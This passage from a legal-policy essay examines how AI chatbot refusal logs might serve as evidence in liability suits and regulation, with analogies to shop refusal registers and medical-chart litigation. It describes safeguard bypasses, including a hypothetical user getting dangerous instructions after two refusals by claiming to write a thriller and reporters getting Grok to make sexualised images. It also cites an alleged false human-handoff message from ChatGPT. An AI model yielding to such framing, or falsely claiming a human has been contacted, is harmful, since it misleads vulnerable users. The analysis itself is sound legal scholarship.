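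Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of a needless refusal, so each side would hire an expert to estimate one. Adler's alternative might do much better than this stricter filter because it affects only people the system has just refused twice. The developer's records could show how many such people there are and what they usually ask next.

She should also ask which requests the developer counted as harmful to reach the denominator of one million. If it counted only those its filter flagged, it left out the disguised requests, which are the most likely to get through. Suppose the system answered another 4,000 of those. It would then have answered 5,000 out of 1,004,000 harmful requests, and the refusal rate would fall to 99.5%. The record would satisfy Kamimura's completeness invariant either way, because those 4,000 exchanges would already be in the log as ordinary answers.

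Counting requests instead of people also makes a filter look more effective. The system refused two of Cole's three requests, but he still got his answer. If the million requests came from 10,000 people who each tried 100 times, and every try had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 950 of those people, or nearly one in ten, would have got at least one answer despite a refusal rate of 99.9%.

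The rate is more informative when the developer measures it the same way over time. If it fell from 99.9% to 99% after an update, harmful answers would have risen from 1,000 to 10,000, and the previous version would be a ready-made alternative design. The developer would then need to show what users gained from the update.

A court would probably treat an occasional bad answer among the 1,000 as a result of the design, because Cole used the same software as everyone else. That would make it hard for Adler to avoid the comparison by calling the answer a manufacturing defect. The argument works for bottles because each one is a separate object, so a soft drink company can't defend itself over an exploding bottle by pointing to 999 sound ones. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling* (1944), where a bottle broke in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that the maker should pay however careful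 it had been, a view that later became California law.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025, shows how much the type of claim matters. The plaintiff argued that OpenAI was at fault simply for running a system that makes mistakes. The judge answered that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports. The judge also gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce errors. Product liability is strict, so effort alone would count for less, though Adler would still have to prove a defect, not just an error.

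### Misuse

Cole lied to the chatbot and used its answer to commit a crime, so the developer would plead misuse. OpenAI did so in *Raine*, where it blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" in its response to the complaint (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, but such terms would help a developer less against Adler, who never agreed to any.

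Misuse generally defeats a claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and refusal records are strong evidence of foresight. A developer that builds a filter category for requests about poisonous gas expects to receive some. Its logs may also show thousands of people rephrasing refused requests as fiction. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages the developer pays.

Jess Miers, an internet lawyer, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. That seems right if getting around them takes skill or persistence. Claiming to be writing a thriller takes neither, and if the logs show the claim usually works, a jury could decide the safeguard was not reasonable.

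Congress could take the question away from juries. In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress bar states from holding developers responsible for other people's illegal use of their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* examines where a duty to design safely would end and liability for other people's conduct would begin. Adler's claim involves both. If Congress enacted a broad version of the recommendation, she could lose before a court considered the filter, while a family whose child had died by suicide might still be able to sue.

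### Warnings and needless refusals

In a failure-to-warn claim, refusals and safety flags help prove that the developer knew of the danger, but Adler would struggle to show causation. Cole wanted something dangerous, so a warning would not have deterred him, and his neighbour would not have seen a label on the chatbot.

The theory works better for parents. The mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge let that claim proceed. Warnings can also protect a developer, as OpenAI's repeated notices about inaccurate output did in *Walters*. A notice that safeguards weaken in long chats might do the same, but people like Cole would also learn from it how to weaken them.

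Some safety messages may be misleading. The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT showed their son a message about a handoff to a human when it had not connected him to anyone. A developer counting redirections in its logs might record that message as a successful safeguard.

A needless refusal could in principle be a defect, just as a smoke alarm that fails to sound can be defective. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do after a child swallows drain cleaner, and a filter blocks the question because it mentions poison. If the delay made the injury worse, the refusal record would be the parent's main evidence. But the parent would have to explain why they didn't ring a poison centre, and a jury may doubt that ordinary consumers expect a general chatbot to handle emergencies.

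The claim would be stronger if the company had sold the tool to hospitals for looking up antidotes. Product liability would seldom cover a refusal that caused only financial loss. No court is known to have held a developer liable for a needless refusal.

### Is a chatbot a product?

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which courts have not settled. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway held in May 2025 that Character.AI's app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it. The alleged design defects included having no age checks and no way to report a problem. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that she also let the mother sue Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that the app was built on Google's technology. The case settled, so no appeals court has reviewed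 her reasoning.

Adler's claim falls on both sides of Conway's distinction. She was injured by information, and courts have long refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that they could not bring a product liability claim over the book's contents. The two refusals help Adler distinguish her case because the chatbot, unlike a book, had a mechanism for withholding information from a dangerous reader. She can argue that her complaint is about that mechanism, which worked at 21:16 but not at 21:31.

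Google disagrees with this approach. In a case over another user's suicide, it argued that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

California trial judges have split over whether product liability applies to social media, according to SCOCAblog. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that the platforms were services and did not fit product liability law. The jury never considered the product claims, but it found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. In *Neville v. Snap*, another judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and allowed the product claims to continue. SCOCAblog argues for the second approach because companies make an app once and distribute the same design to everyone.

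Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, see courts moving from the general question to whether a particular feature works like a safety mechanism or another familiar part of a product. They warn that even a defendant who eventually wins may first have to disclose a great deal about its design decisions and internal testing. Refusal records could therefore be disclosed even if the developer later wins by arguing that its chatbot is a service.

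The most important test may be the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated these twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine* and *Shamblin*, on 3 February. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the plaintiffs in *Raine* and one other case opposed it. The order puts the cases before one judge for their shared issues but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. According to National Law Review, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

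The petition that led to the order alleges that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress, and that its persistent memory, which stores intimate details about users, is one of the features that foster dependency. If the plaintiffs prove the allegation about memory, they could ask why a system that can store personal details across conversations can't also store the fact that it recently refused a user.

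As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court.

### Section 230 as a defence

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 in *Raine*. Since the statute covers only information that someone else provided, OpenAI has to argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's replies. It could point to the user's prompts or the training data, but neither contains the finished answer. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot had quoted a web page.

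Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that courts have so far decided most chatbot cases without relying on Section 230. Claims about a system's design have been more likely to survive than claims about publishing. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have also been reluctant to apply the statute early in cases, such as *Bouck v. Meta*, where plaintiffs allege that a company's AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck* assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that the decision does not bind other courts.

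A filter's failure to consider earlier refusals is clearly a question of design, so Adler has a good chance of avoiding Section 230. The developer might have a better chance of using the statute against someone who complains of a needless refusal, because another part of it protects good-faith efforts to restrict access to objectionable material. But it is unclear whether declining to write something counts as restricting access to it.

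### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon be clearer on the first question. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and its recitals mention AI systems and software used through the cloud. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so a model's release date could decide which rules apply. Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not mention software.

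The recitals also say that information is not a product, so the problem in *Winter* remains. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer will say that its chatbot's answer was only advice, and Adler will say again that she is complaining about the software that failed to stop that answer.

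Suppose she lives in France and Cole used a model released in 2027. She would have to prove a defect, her injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, which could count against a company that sells a safety filter on its own.

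Under Article 9, once Adler has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so handing over millions of unexplained hashes might not be enough. Cole's phone could provide Adler's initial evidence if the police had recovered the chat.

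Article 10 then gives her several presumptions, which the developer can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose under Article 9. It does the same if she proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The court presumes causation if she has established a defect and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it.
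- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she is trying to prove is likely.

If a developer has the records of Cole's chat and refuses to produce them, the court would therefore presume that the chatbot was defective, and Adler would not have to prove why the developer withheld them. In an American federal court, she would need evidence that the developer intended to deprive her of lost data before the judge could instruct the jury to draw an adverse inference.

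A developer that never kept any records is in a better position, at least at first. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the developer hasn't disobeyed an order by failing to produce a log that doesn't exist. Adler could check the claim that no log exists against the company's published retention periods. If the claim is true, she would turn to the presumption for excessively difficult cases, and the lack of records might help her show the difficulty. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with the chat from Cole's phone and an expert who had repeated the conversation with the same model. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption without any record of what its filter did.

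Cole's part in the injury would also matter less than in many American states. Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the injured person. If the court found that a defect in the chatbot helped cause the injury, Adler could recover full damages from the developer, which could then try to recover a share from Cole.

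## What can regulators do with refusal records?

A regulator can use refusal records to check that a company met a legal duty, to test whether its public claims about safety were true, or to reconstruct an incident after someone gets hurt. Regulators can often get the records more easily than Adler, because many of them can demand documents before they sue anyone. Officials in England already inspect simpler refusal records that shops keep on paper.

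### Refusals registers in shops

Shops in England and Wales may not sell alcohol or knives to anyone under 18. Many keep a refusals register, a logbook in which staff note each sale they refuse. Business Companion's *Alcohol*, guidance from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, recommends recording the date, the time, what happened and a description of the would-be buyer. Southwark Council in London prints its own *Refusals Register* (2024). Managers must sign each completed page, and the shop must show the book to council officers or police on request.

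The register supports a legal defence. Selling a knife to a child is an offence even if the shop never intended it, but under section 141A of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 the shop is not convicted if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Southwark Council's *Best practice guidance age restricted sales* (2024) advises staff to log refused sales to show that they are careful. The shop has the burden of proof, so gaps in the register weaken its defence. In Adler's negligence case she has the burden, so gaps in the developer's log may weaken her claim instead.

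A single illegal sale does not by itself defeat the defence. In *Enfield London Borough Council v Argos Ltd* (2008), the High Court upheld the acquittal of a store that had sold a knife to a child. A corner shop in Croydon was less successful in *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010). Two 15-year-olds working with trading standards officers had bought a utility knife there without challenge. The shop had traded for about 35 years with a clean record and had kept a refusals book for 18 months, although no law required one.

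The book was incomplete. One assistant estimated that she refused about one sale a day, but she had made only one entry, so about 20 were missing. She said the manager never checked it. The manager's brother, who was the company's director, said he looked at the book every evening and had noticed mistakes. The entries did not describe the customers, although staff said the descriptions were meant to help them recognise people who came back.

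A lower court criticised the shop's refusals book, signs and staff training, yet was "just persuaded" that the defence succeeded. The High Court held that those findings were inconsistent with an acquittal and directed a conviction. It explained that a business must set up precautions and then make sure that staff follow them. Every missing entry would have recorded a refusal, which the shop wanted to prove it had made, but the gaps still weakened its defence because they suggested that nobody was supervising the system.

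A developer could use a refusal log in the same way, as evidence that its staff read the entries and fixed problems, and the number of refusals would matter less. The Croydon case also shows a limit that better record-keeping would not have removed. The director and one assistant thought a utility knife was a tool and not a knife, so they had no reason to refuse such a sale or log it. Similarly, a filter would not refuse or log a request for poison that it misclassified as a scene in a thriller.

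### Empty books and suspiciously neat ones

Officials don't assume that a shop with an empty refusals register is obeying the law. Tower Hamlets Trading Standards' *Refusals & Incident Book for Age Restricted Goods* (2008) warns shopkeepers that few or no entries may mean that staff are making underage sales or are careless about keeping the book. A shop might also have few entries because it has few young customers, so the number means little without a comparison to the shop's trade.

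A neat register can also look suspicious. In South Ribble Borough Council's *Minutes of Licensing Panel* (2023), a police officer described inspecting the refusals book of a Lancashire shop that had sold a knife to a child and, two weeks later, alcohol to two children. Some entries had no year. The officer thought one person had written all the entries at the same time with the same pen, although the signatures differed. Questioned by the owner's solicitor, he agreed that he was not a handwriting expert. The solicitor suggested that one employee might have written an entry and another signed it. When the panel asked why the book had only 13 entries in a year, the owner said refusals were occasional.

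The panel suspended the shop's licence for three months and ordered it to document monthly checks. It relied partly on the fact that staff had not filled in the book for about a year, which was easier to prove than forgery, and it made no finding that anyone had faked the book. Signed and registered entries would have settled the argument about when they were written, but the year-long gap would still have counted against the owner.

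Electronic registers also have gaps. Business Companion cautions that a till can miss refusals made before the shop assistant scans the product. Likewise, a log that records only refusals by a chatbot's filter would miss Cole's first refusal at 21:14, because the model wrote that refusal itself.

Trading standards officers have a check that does not depend on the book. They send underage volunteers to try to buy things, so they know of some attempts themselves. A regulator could do this with a chatbot by sending test prompts from ordinary-looking accounts, saving the replies and then asking for the matching log entries. Suppose the developer had left out 1% of its entries at random. The chance that the log would contain all of *n* test prompts is:

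> 0.99ⁿ

With 300 prompts, the regulator would have roughly a 95% chance of noticing that something was missing. The regulator could also compare each label with the reply it received, which Kamimura's completeness invariant does not do. The test fails if the developer recognises the test accounts, and it works badly if the developer hides only rare harmful answers that the test prompts do not provoke.

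### What the EU's AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, that article of the AI Act says a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes, which include identifying situations where the system may present a risk and helping the provider monitor it after release. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use these systems.

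These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

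An ordinary chatbot is usually outside these rules. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management as examples of high-risk uses. Cole's evening chat is not one of these, but if an employer used the same model to rank job applicants, the logging duties would probably apply to that system. The providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also track and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to count refusals.

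Even a high-risk system need not log every refusal. Article 12 does not mention refusals, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Zhao similarly criticizes Article 12 for leaving open which records would settle a given claim about a system. The sensible reading is that a refusal should be logged when it helps to identify a risk. If an exam-marking system kept refusing to mark essays by pupils who write in a second language, the provider could hardly monitor the system without recording those refusals.

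American credit law is much more specific. A lender that rejects an applicant must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, even when software makes the decision. The applicant therefore has a copy of part of the record, whereas a chatbot user who gets a refusal may learn only that the system won't help. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that handled identity checks for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that nobody could trace the agents' activity logs to the decisions they belonged to.

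The 2026 regulation also strengthens enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can inspect the companies it supervises directly, demand information from them, and fine them if that information is incomplete or misleading. It may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so Adler cannot count on getting a copy from the Office. A breach of the Act could still help her in a European civil court, because it might lead the judge to presume a defect.

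### Grok and a claim nobody could check

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. Many of the people were women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

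The public heard different accounts of the safeguards. In early January, the Grok account posted that there had been lapses and urgent fixes were under way. X then limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. The same day, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

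Regulators wanted evidence, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded an explanation within days. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened its own investigation later that month. California's attorney general also began an investigation and wrote to xAI demanding that it stop the creation of such images. Attorneys general from 35 states and territories wrote to the company as well.

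The Commission's order was broad enough to cover refusal logs, if X had any. As with Adler's filter entries, what was left to preserve would depend on the deletion schedule. An order on 8 January would have saved entries from 9 December onwards under a 30-day schedule, which covers the whole episode, but under a 7-day schedule the entries from the first week of the trouble would already have been deleted.

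Outsiders could test Musk's claim without any logs. After the new restrictions, Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok, often telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. These results are strong evidence that the safeguards were weak. They don't directly refute Musk's claim, which was about illegal images, because the law on such pictures varies from place to place.

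The claim was also too vague to audit. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version might read, "From 15 to 31 January 2026, Grok on X refused every request to put a real person from a photograph into revealing clothes." The records would be X's request log, its saved images, and the results of outside tests. One confirmed image of such a person in revealing clothes, made by Grok on X in that period, would contradict the claim.

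Kamimura's verifiable refusal records would have let regulators check how many requests X had logged as refused before and after each change. But regulators would still have needed to look at the images to find sexual ones that Grok's filter had missed.

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have published a finding on how many of these requests Grok refused. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the ban on selling a system applies if making such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse.

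This ban does apply to ordinary chatbots. The regulation's introductory recitals list refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and treat them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent" the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider does not have to keep a refusal log, but without one it would struggle to show that its safeguards meet this standard. The log could also be used against the provider. If thousands of users got around a refusal by changing one word and the provider did nothing for a month, the entries would be evidence that it had failed to correct known misuse.

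### State attorneys general and advertised safety

American states can challenge safety claims under their consumer protection laws, which generally forbid businesses from misleading the public. An attorney general usually has to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered. This is easier than proving, as Adler must, that a particular answer caused an injury. Attorneys general can typically demand documents before deciding whether to sue.

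In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to NPR, the state alleges that the company failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe and reliable, including for children. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

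A state bringing such a case would start with a dated advertisement or public statement, then request refusals, answers and safety flags from the same period, preferably broken down by user age and conversation length. OpenAI's admission about long conversations suggests that its records might show refusals becoming rarer after, for example, the fortieth message. If they did, and the company kept describing ChatGPT as safe for children without mentioning this, the state would have good evidence that the marketing misled parents. The records would help OpenAI if they showed no such drop until after the advertisement ran.

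The claim's wording matters because courts often treat vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is puffery, although parents may take that word more literally than "delightful". "Industry-leading" sounds more specific, but testing it would require comparable records from other companies, and developers don't count refusals in the same way. NPR also quotes OpenAI as having a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence. The policy describes what the company does when it finds misuse, so one harmful answer would not prove the claim false, but a record of staff finding such misuse and leaving the account open might.

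Refusal records are of little use for some of the October allegations. A chatbot that goes along with a delusion may never refuse, and its filter may flag nothing. A state would need the conversations themselves. It might then use the lack of flags as evidence that the safeguard did not cover a danger the company had told parents it was handling.

### Reconstructing an incident

After an injury, a regulator wants to know what happened and in what order. For Cole's chat, it would need the full text, the model version, the filter's settings at 21:31, the safety flag, and the time an employee first saw it. The refusals would provide two of the events in that timeline. Florida's attorney general could use this kind of reconstruction in a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI, which NPR reports concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

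Records organised by account can split one person's history. OpenAI says it did not know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account until after the attack. An investigator who looked only at the account OpenAI had banned would have found the flag and the ban but none of the later conversations. Linking accounts would help investigators, but it would also mean keeping more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

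Three recent state laws require reports about AI safety, but none requires a count of refusals. California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, requires a count of crisis referrals.

| Law | What the company must report | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests |
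| California SB 243, with annual reports from July 2027 | The number of crisis referrals in the previous year, and the protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts | Yes, the state must publish the data |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Incident reports appear to have a similar exemption |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act target disasters. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), explains that the law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain events, such as a chemical weapon attack. Adler's injury would fall far below that threshold.

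Refusal records could still matter under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's published safety framework says its model reliably refuses to help with nerve agents, but the developer's own records show that the model helps with one such request in five. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and the records would be central to the case. The law protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the attorney general would also want to know who had seen those figures.

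The referral count under SB 243 would be hard to interpret. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have a sensitive detector, many users in distress, or a filter that often refers people who aren't in distress. The law does not require companies to report how many users they have or how many crises their systems missed, and either number would make the count more informative. If Cole's chatbot qualified as a companion chatbot, the count would include the message at 21:20 but not the two refusals or the harmful answer. Developers of general-purpose chatbots may dispute whether the law covers their products.

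An exemption from public-records requests is much weaker than an evidentiary privilege. It stops a journalist from getting an incident report from the state but does not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy or the underlying logs. None of the three laws appears to make the reports inadmissible in a lawsuit. Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for damages and could compare the published referral total with company records obtained in discovery.

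## What does litigation over medical records show?

American courts have spent decades hearing cases about medical charts, which resemble refusal logs in several ways. A hospital keeps a chart to guide a patient's treatment, but if the patient sues, the chart often determines the outcome. The patient may have been under anaesthetic or only a few days old, and most of the people who can describe what happened work for the defendant. Adler has the same difficulty, since she never saw Cole's chat. Cases about charts therefore give some idea of what a judge might do if a developer's log had a gap or if someone had changed it.

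### When the chart has a gap

Gregoria Valcin had a sterilization operation at a Miami hospital. A year and a half later, an ectopic pregnancy ruptured and nearly killed her. Her expert could not say whether the surgeon had been careless, because her file seemed to have no adequate account of the operation. The trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial.

An appeals court proposed two rules to help a patient whose hospital could not produce the account of her surgery. If the hospital had lost the account carelessly, the jury would presume that the surgery was negligent unless the hospital proved otherwise. If someone had deliberately left it out or lost it, the hospital would lose the case automatically. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), the Florida Supreme Court kept a version of the first rule. It struck down the second because a defendant must have a chance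 to answer and judges already had other ways to punish deliberate destruction.

The surviving rule applies only when the record is missing or inadequate because of the defendant's negligence and the patient shows the judge that the gap hinders her ability to make a basic case. The hospital then has to persuade the jury, not merely produce some evidence. Justice Adkins, who wrote the opinion, explained that otherwise the surgeon's own selective memories would be enough to remove the presumption, and the patient would still have no record to contradict them. Adkins also warned that careless record-keeping does not in itself mean the surgery was careless.

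If the developer lost the text of Cole's chat but kept the safety flag from 21:31, no expert could tell whether the answer gave him working instructions, so the loss would hinder Adler. Under Florida's rule, the developer might have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. But if the police recovered the whole chat from Cole's phone, Adler would not need the presumption and would probably not get it.

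A plaintiff would be unwise to rely on the presumption alone. In *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer* (2001), a Florida appeals case, a family blamed a girl's jaw disorder on the company that gave her anaesthetic for sinus surgery and on the clinic where she recovered. The trial judge applied the presumption to both. The clinic settled, and the jury held the anaesthetic company 20% responsible. The appeals court reversed because the only inadequate notes covered the girl's recovery, which the clinic was responsible for recording. The family had also called no expert to testify that the company's care was substandard. The court refused them a second trial because they had known for two years that the company disputed the presumption.

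This could matter a good deal for chatbots, because one company often trains the model and another builds the app. *Kretzer* suggests that if the app company lost the chat, Adler could not use the missing record against the company that trained the model.

A bigger obstacle is that Florida law required the hospital to keep surgical notes, while no general American law requires a developer to keep chats or refusal records. A developer that had followed its usual deletion schedule could therefore argue that it lost nothing through negligence. Florida courts have applied the presumption outside medicine, including in a case about two bolts that a defendant had destroyed, but it is much less clear that the presumption would apply to a log that a developer never created.

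### Proving causation without the notes

Alaska went further in a case about Jacob Sweet, who had seizures in an Anchorage hospital when he was ten days old and has severe brain damage. The hospital could not find the nursing notes for the day before his worst seizure. His mother said she had told staff about several "stiffening spells" that day, but his doctor remembered hearing about far fewer. The notes might have settled the question and shown how long his intravenous drip had not been working.

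The trial judge made the hospital prove that it had not been careless, but left Jacob's parents to prove that any carelessness had caused his injuries. In *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence in Washington* (1995), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the hospital should also have had to disprove causation, unless it had an excuse for losing the notes. The family still lost this part of the case because the jury had already decided that the hospital had proved its care was adequate, and never considered causation.

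Adler would benefit more from Alaska's rule than from Florida's. The developer's best argument on causation is that someone as persistent as Cole would have found the instructions elsewhere, and in Alaska the developer might have to prove that. But the result in *Sweet* suggests that shifting the burden wouldn't guarantee Adler a win. A developer with good evidence of how it tested its filter could lose the record of Cole's chat and still persuade a jury that it had been careful.

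The Alaska court thought this remedy was sufficient and saw no need for a separate claim over the carelessly lost notes. ALFA International's *Hospitality & Retail* (2021), a survey of state law, reports that Alaska's highest court had considered an adverse inference for careless loss but had not yet approved one.

### California's refusal to create a new claim

In California, a boy named Kristopher Bowyer sued a hospital over injuries he allegedly suffered from a lack of oxygen during birth. The hospital could not find the paper strips that recorded his heartbeat during labour. He accused it of destroying them and sought separate damages for that, including punitive damages.

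In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court (Bowyer)* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to allow the claim. It held that someone who knows, or should know, about the destruction before the main case ends cannot sue the other party separately for it. The court reasoned partly that nobody could say what the strips would have shown, so a jury would have to guess how much losing them had harmed him. It also feared endless litigation and thought that people might keep things of no apparent value indefinitely to avoid being sued.

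It pointed to remedies that already existed. The main one is to infer that the missing evidence would have hurt whoever destroyed it. In an English case from 1722, a jeweller failed to produce a jewel that a chimney sweep had given him to value, and the judge told the jury to assume it was of the best quality. California judges can also treat facts as proved, exclude evidence or decide the whole case against the party at fault. Deliberately destroying evidence can be a crime as well.

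If the developer erased Cole's chat after receiving a letter from Adler's lawyer, Adler could ask for any of these remedies in her own lawsuit. She could ask for much less if the developer had lost the chat by accident, because the California inference depends on wilful suppression. A later appeals court decision, *Coprich v. Superior Court (Liberty Mutual Ins. Co.)* (2000), also rejected a separate claim for negligent loss.

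The court's concern about hoarding records applies more strongly to chatbots than to hospitals. A hospital that keeps too much has to store extra paper about its own patients, but a developer that kept every chat to avoid lawsuits would hold the private conversations of millions of people, nearly all of whom will never be involved in a lawsuit.

Florida and Alaska are more generous to plaintiffs than the federal courts, where Rule 37(e) allows an adverse inference only when records were lost intentionally. The same gap in a log could therefore shift the burden of proof in one state and have little effect in another.

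### Who opened the chart, and when

Most charts are now electronic, and federal law requires hospitals to keep an audit trail, an automatic list of who opened each chart, when, and what they did with it. Patients' lawyers want the trail because it can contradict both the chart and what the staff say.

JD Supra describes a case in which a twin died in the womb about half an hour before delivery. A nurse said she had watched the heart monitor closely through an eight-hour shift, but the mother remembered seeing her only once or twice. The audit trail showed that the nurse had made most of her entries at the end of the shift. A jury would reasonably give less weight to notes written hours later, even though each entry might still have been accurate.

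Cynthia Gilbert went to a hospital in Rochester, New York, in November 2013 with severe abdominal pain and vomiting. Staff diagnosed constipation and sent her home after five or six hours, and she died the next day of a twisted bowel. Her chart did not show whether the doctor in charge had looked at it. The hospital argued that her family could not have the chart's audit trail unless they first questioned the chart's authenticity. In *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), the New York Supreme Court, Monroe County, which is a trial court, disagreed and ordered the hospital to hand over the trail. The judge reasoned that a trail is also relevant when a case depends on who received what information and when.

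Adler needs this information about the flag at 21:31. The refusal log would not include it, but the developer's review system may record when an employee first opened the chat. If someone opened it on Tuesday but did not close the account until Saturday, her claim of notice would be much stronger. The record would not prove that anyone read or understood the chat.

Three years later an appeals court in Brooklyn decided *Vargas v. Lee* (2019). Jose Vargas had foot surgery, developed gangrene and lost his leg below the knee. The hospital first gave his lawyers an incomplete file and later added more than 1,400 pages. The trial judge required a special reason to order the audit trail, but the appeals court applied the ordinary test of whether the trail was reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence. It thought the trail would help show what care Vargas had received and whether the hospital's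 file was complete and unaltered. The request was narrow, covering only 17 days. A hospital executive had sworn that compiling the trail would be "time-consuming" but gave too little detail to convince the court.

New York courts have not applied *Vargas* uniformly. In 2025, a trial judge relied on *Punter*, a Manhattan case, and required a patient who had not yet tried other kinds of discovery to make a good-faith showing that pages of the electronic records were missing, lost or altered. That is difficult for a patient who wants the audit trail in order to find out whether anyone altered the records.

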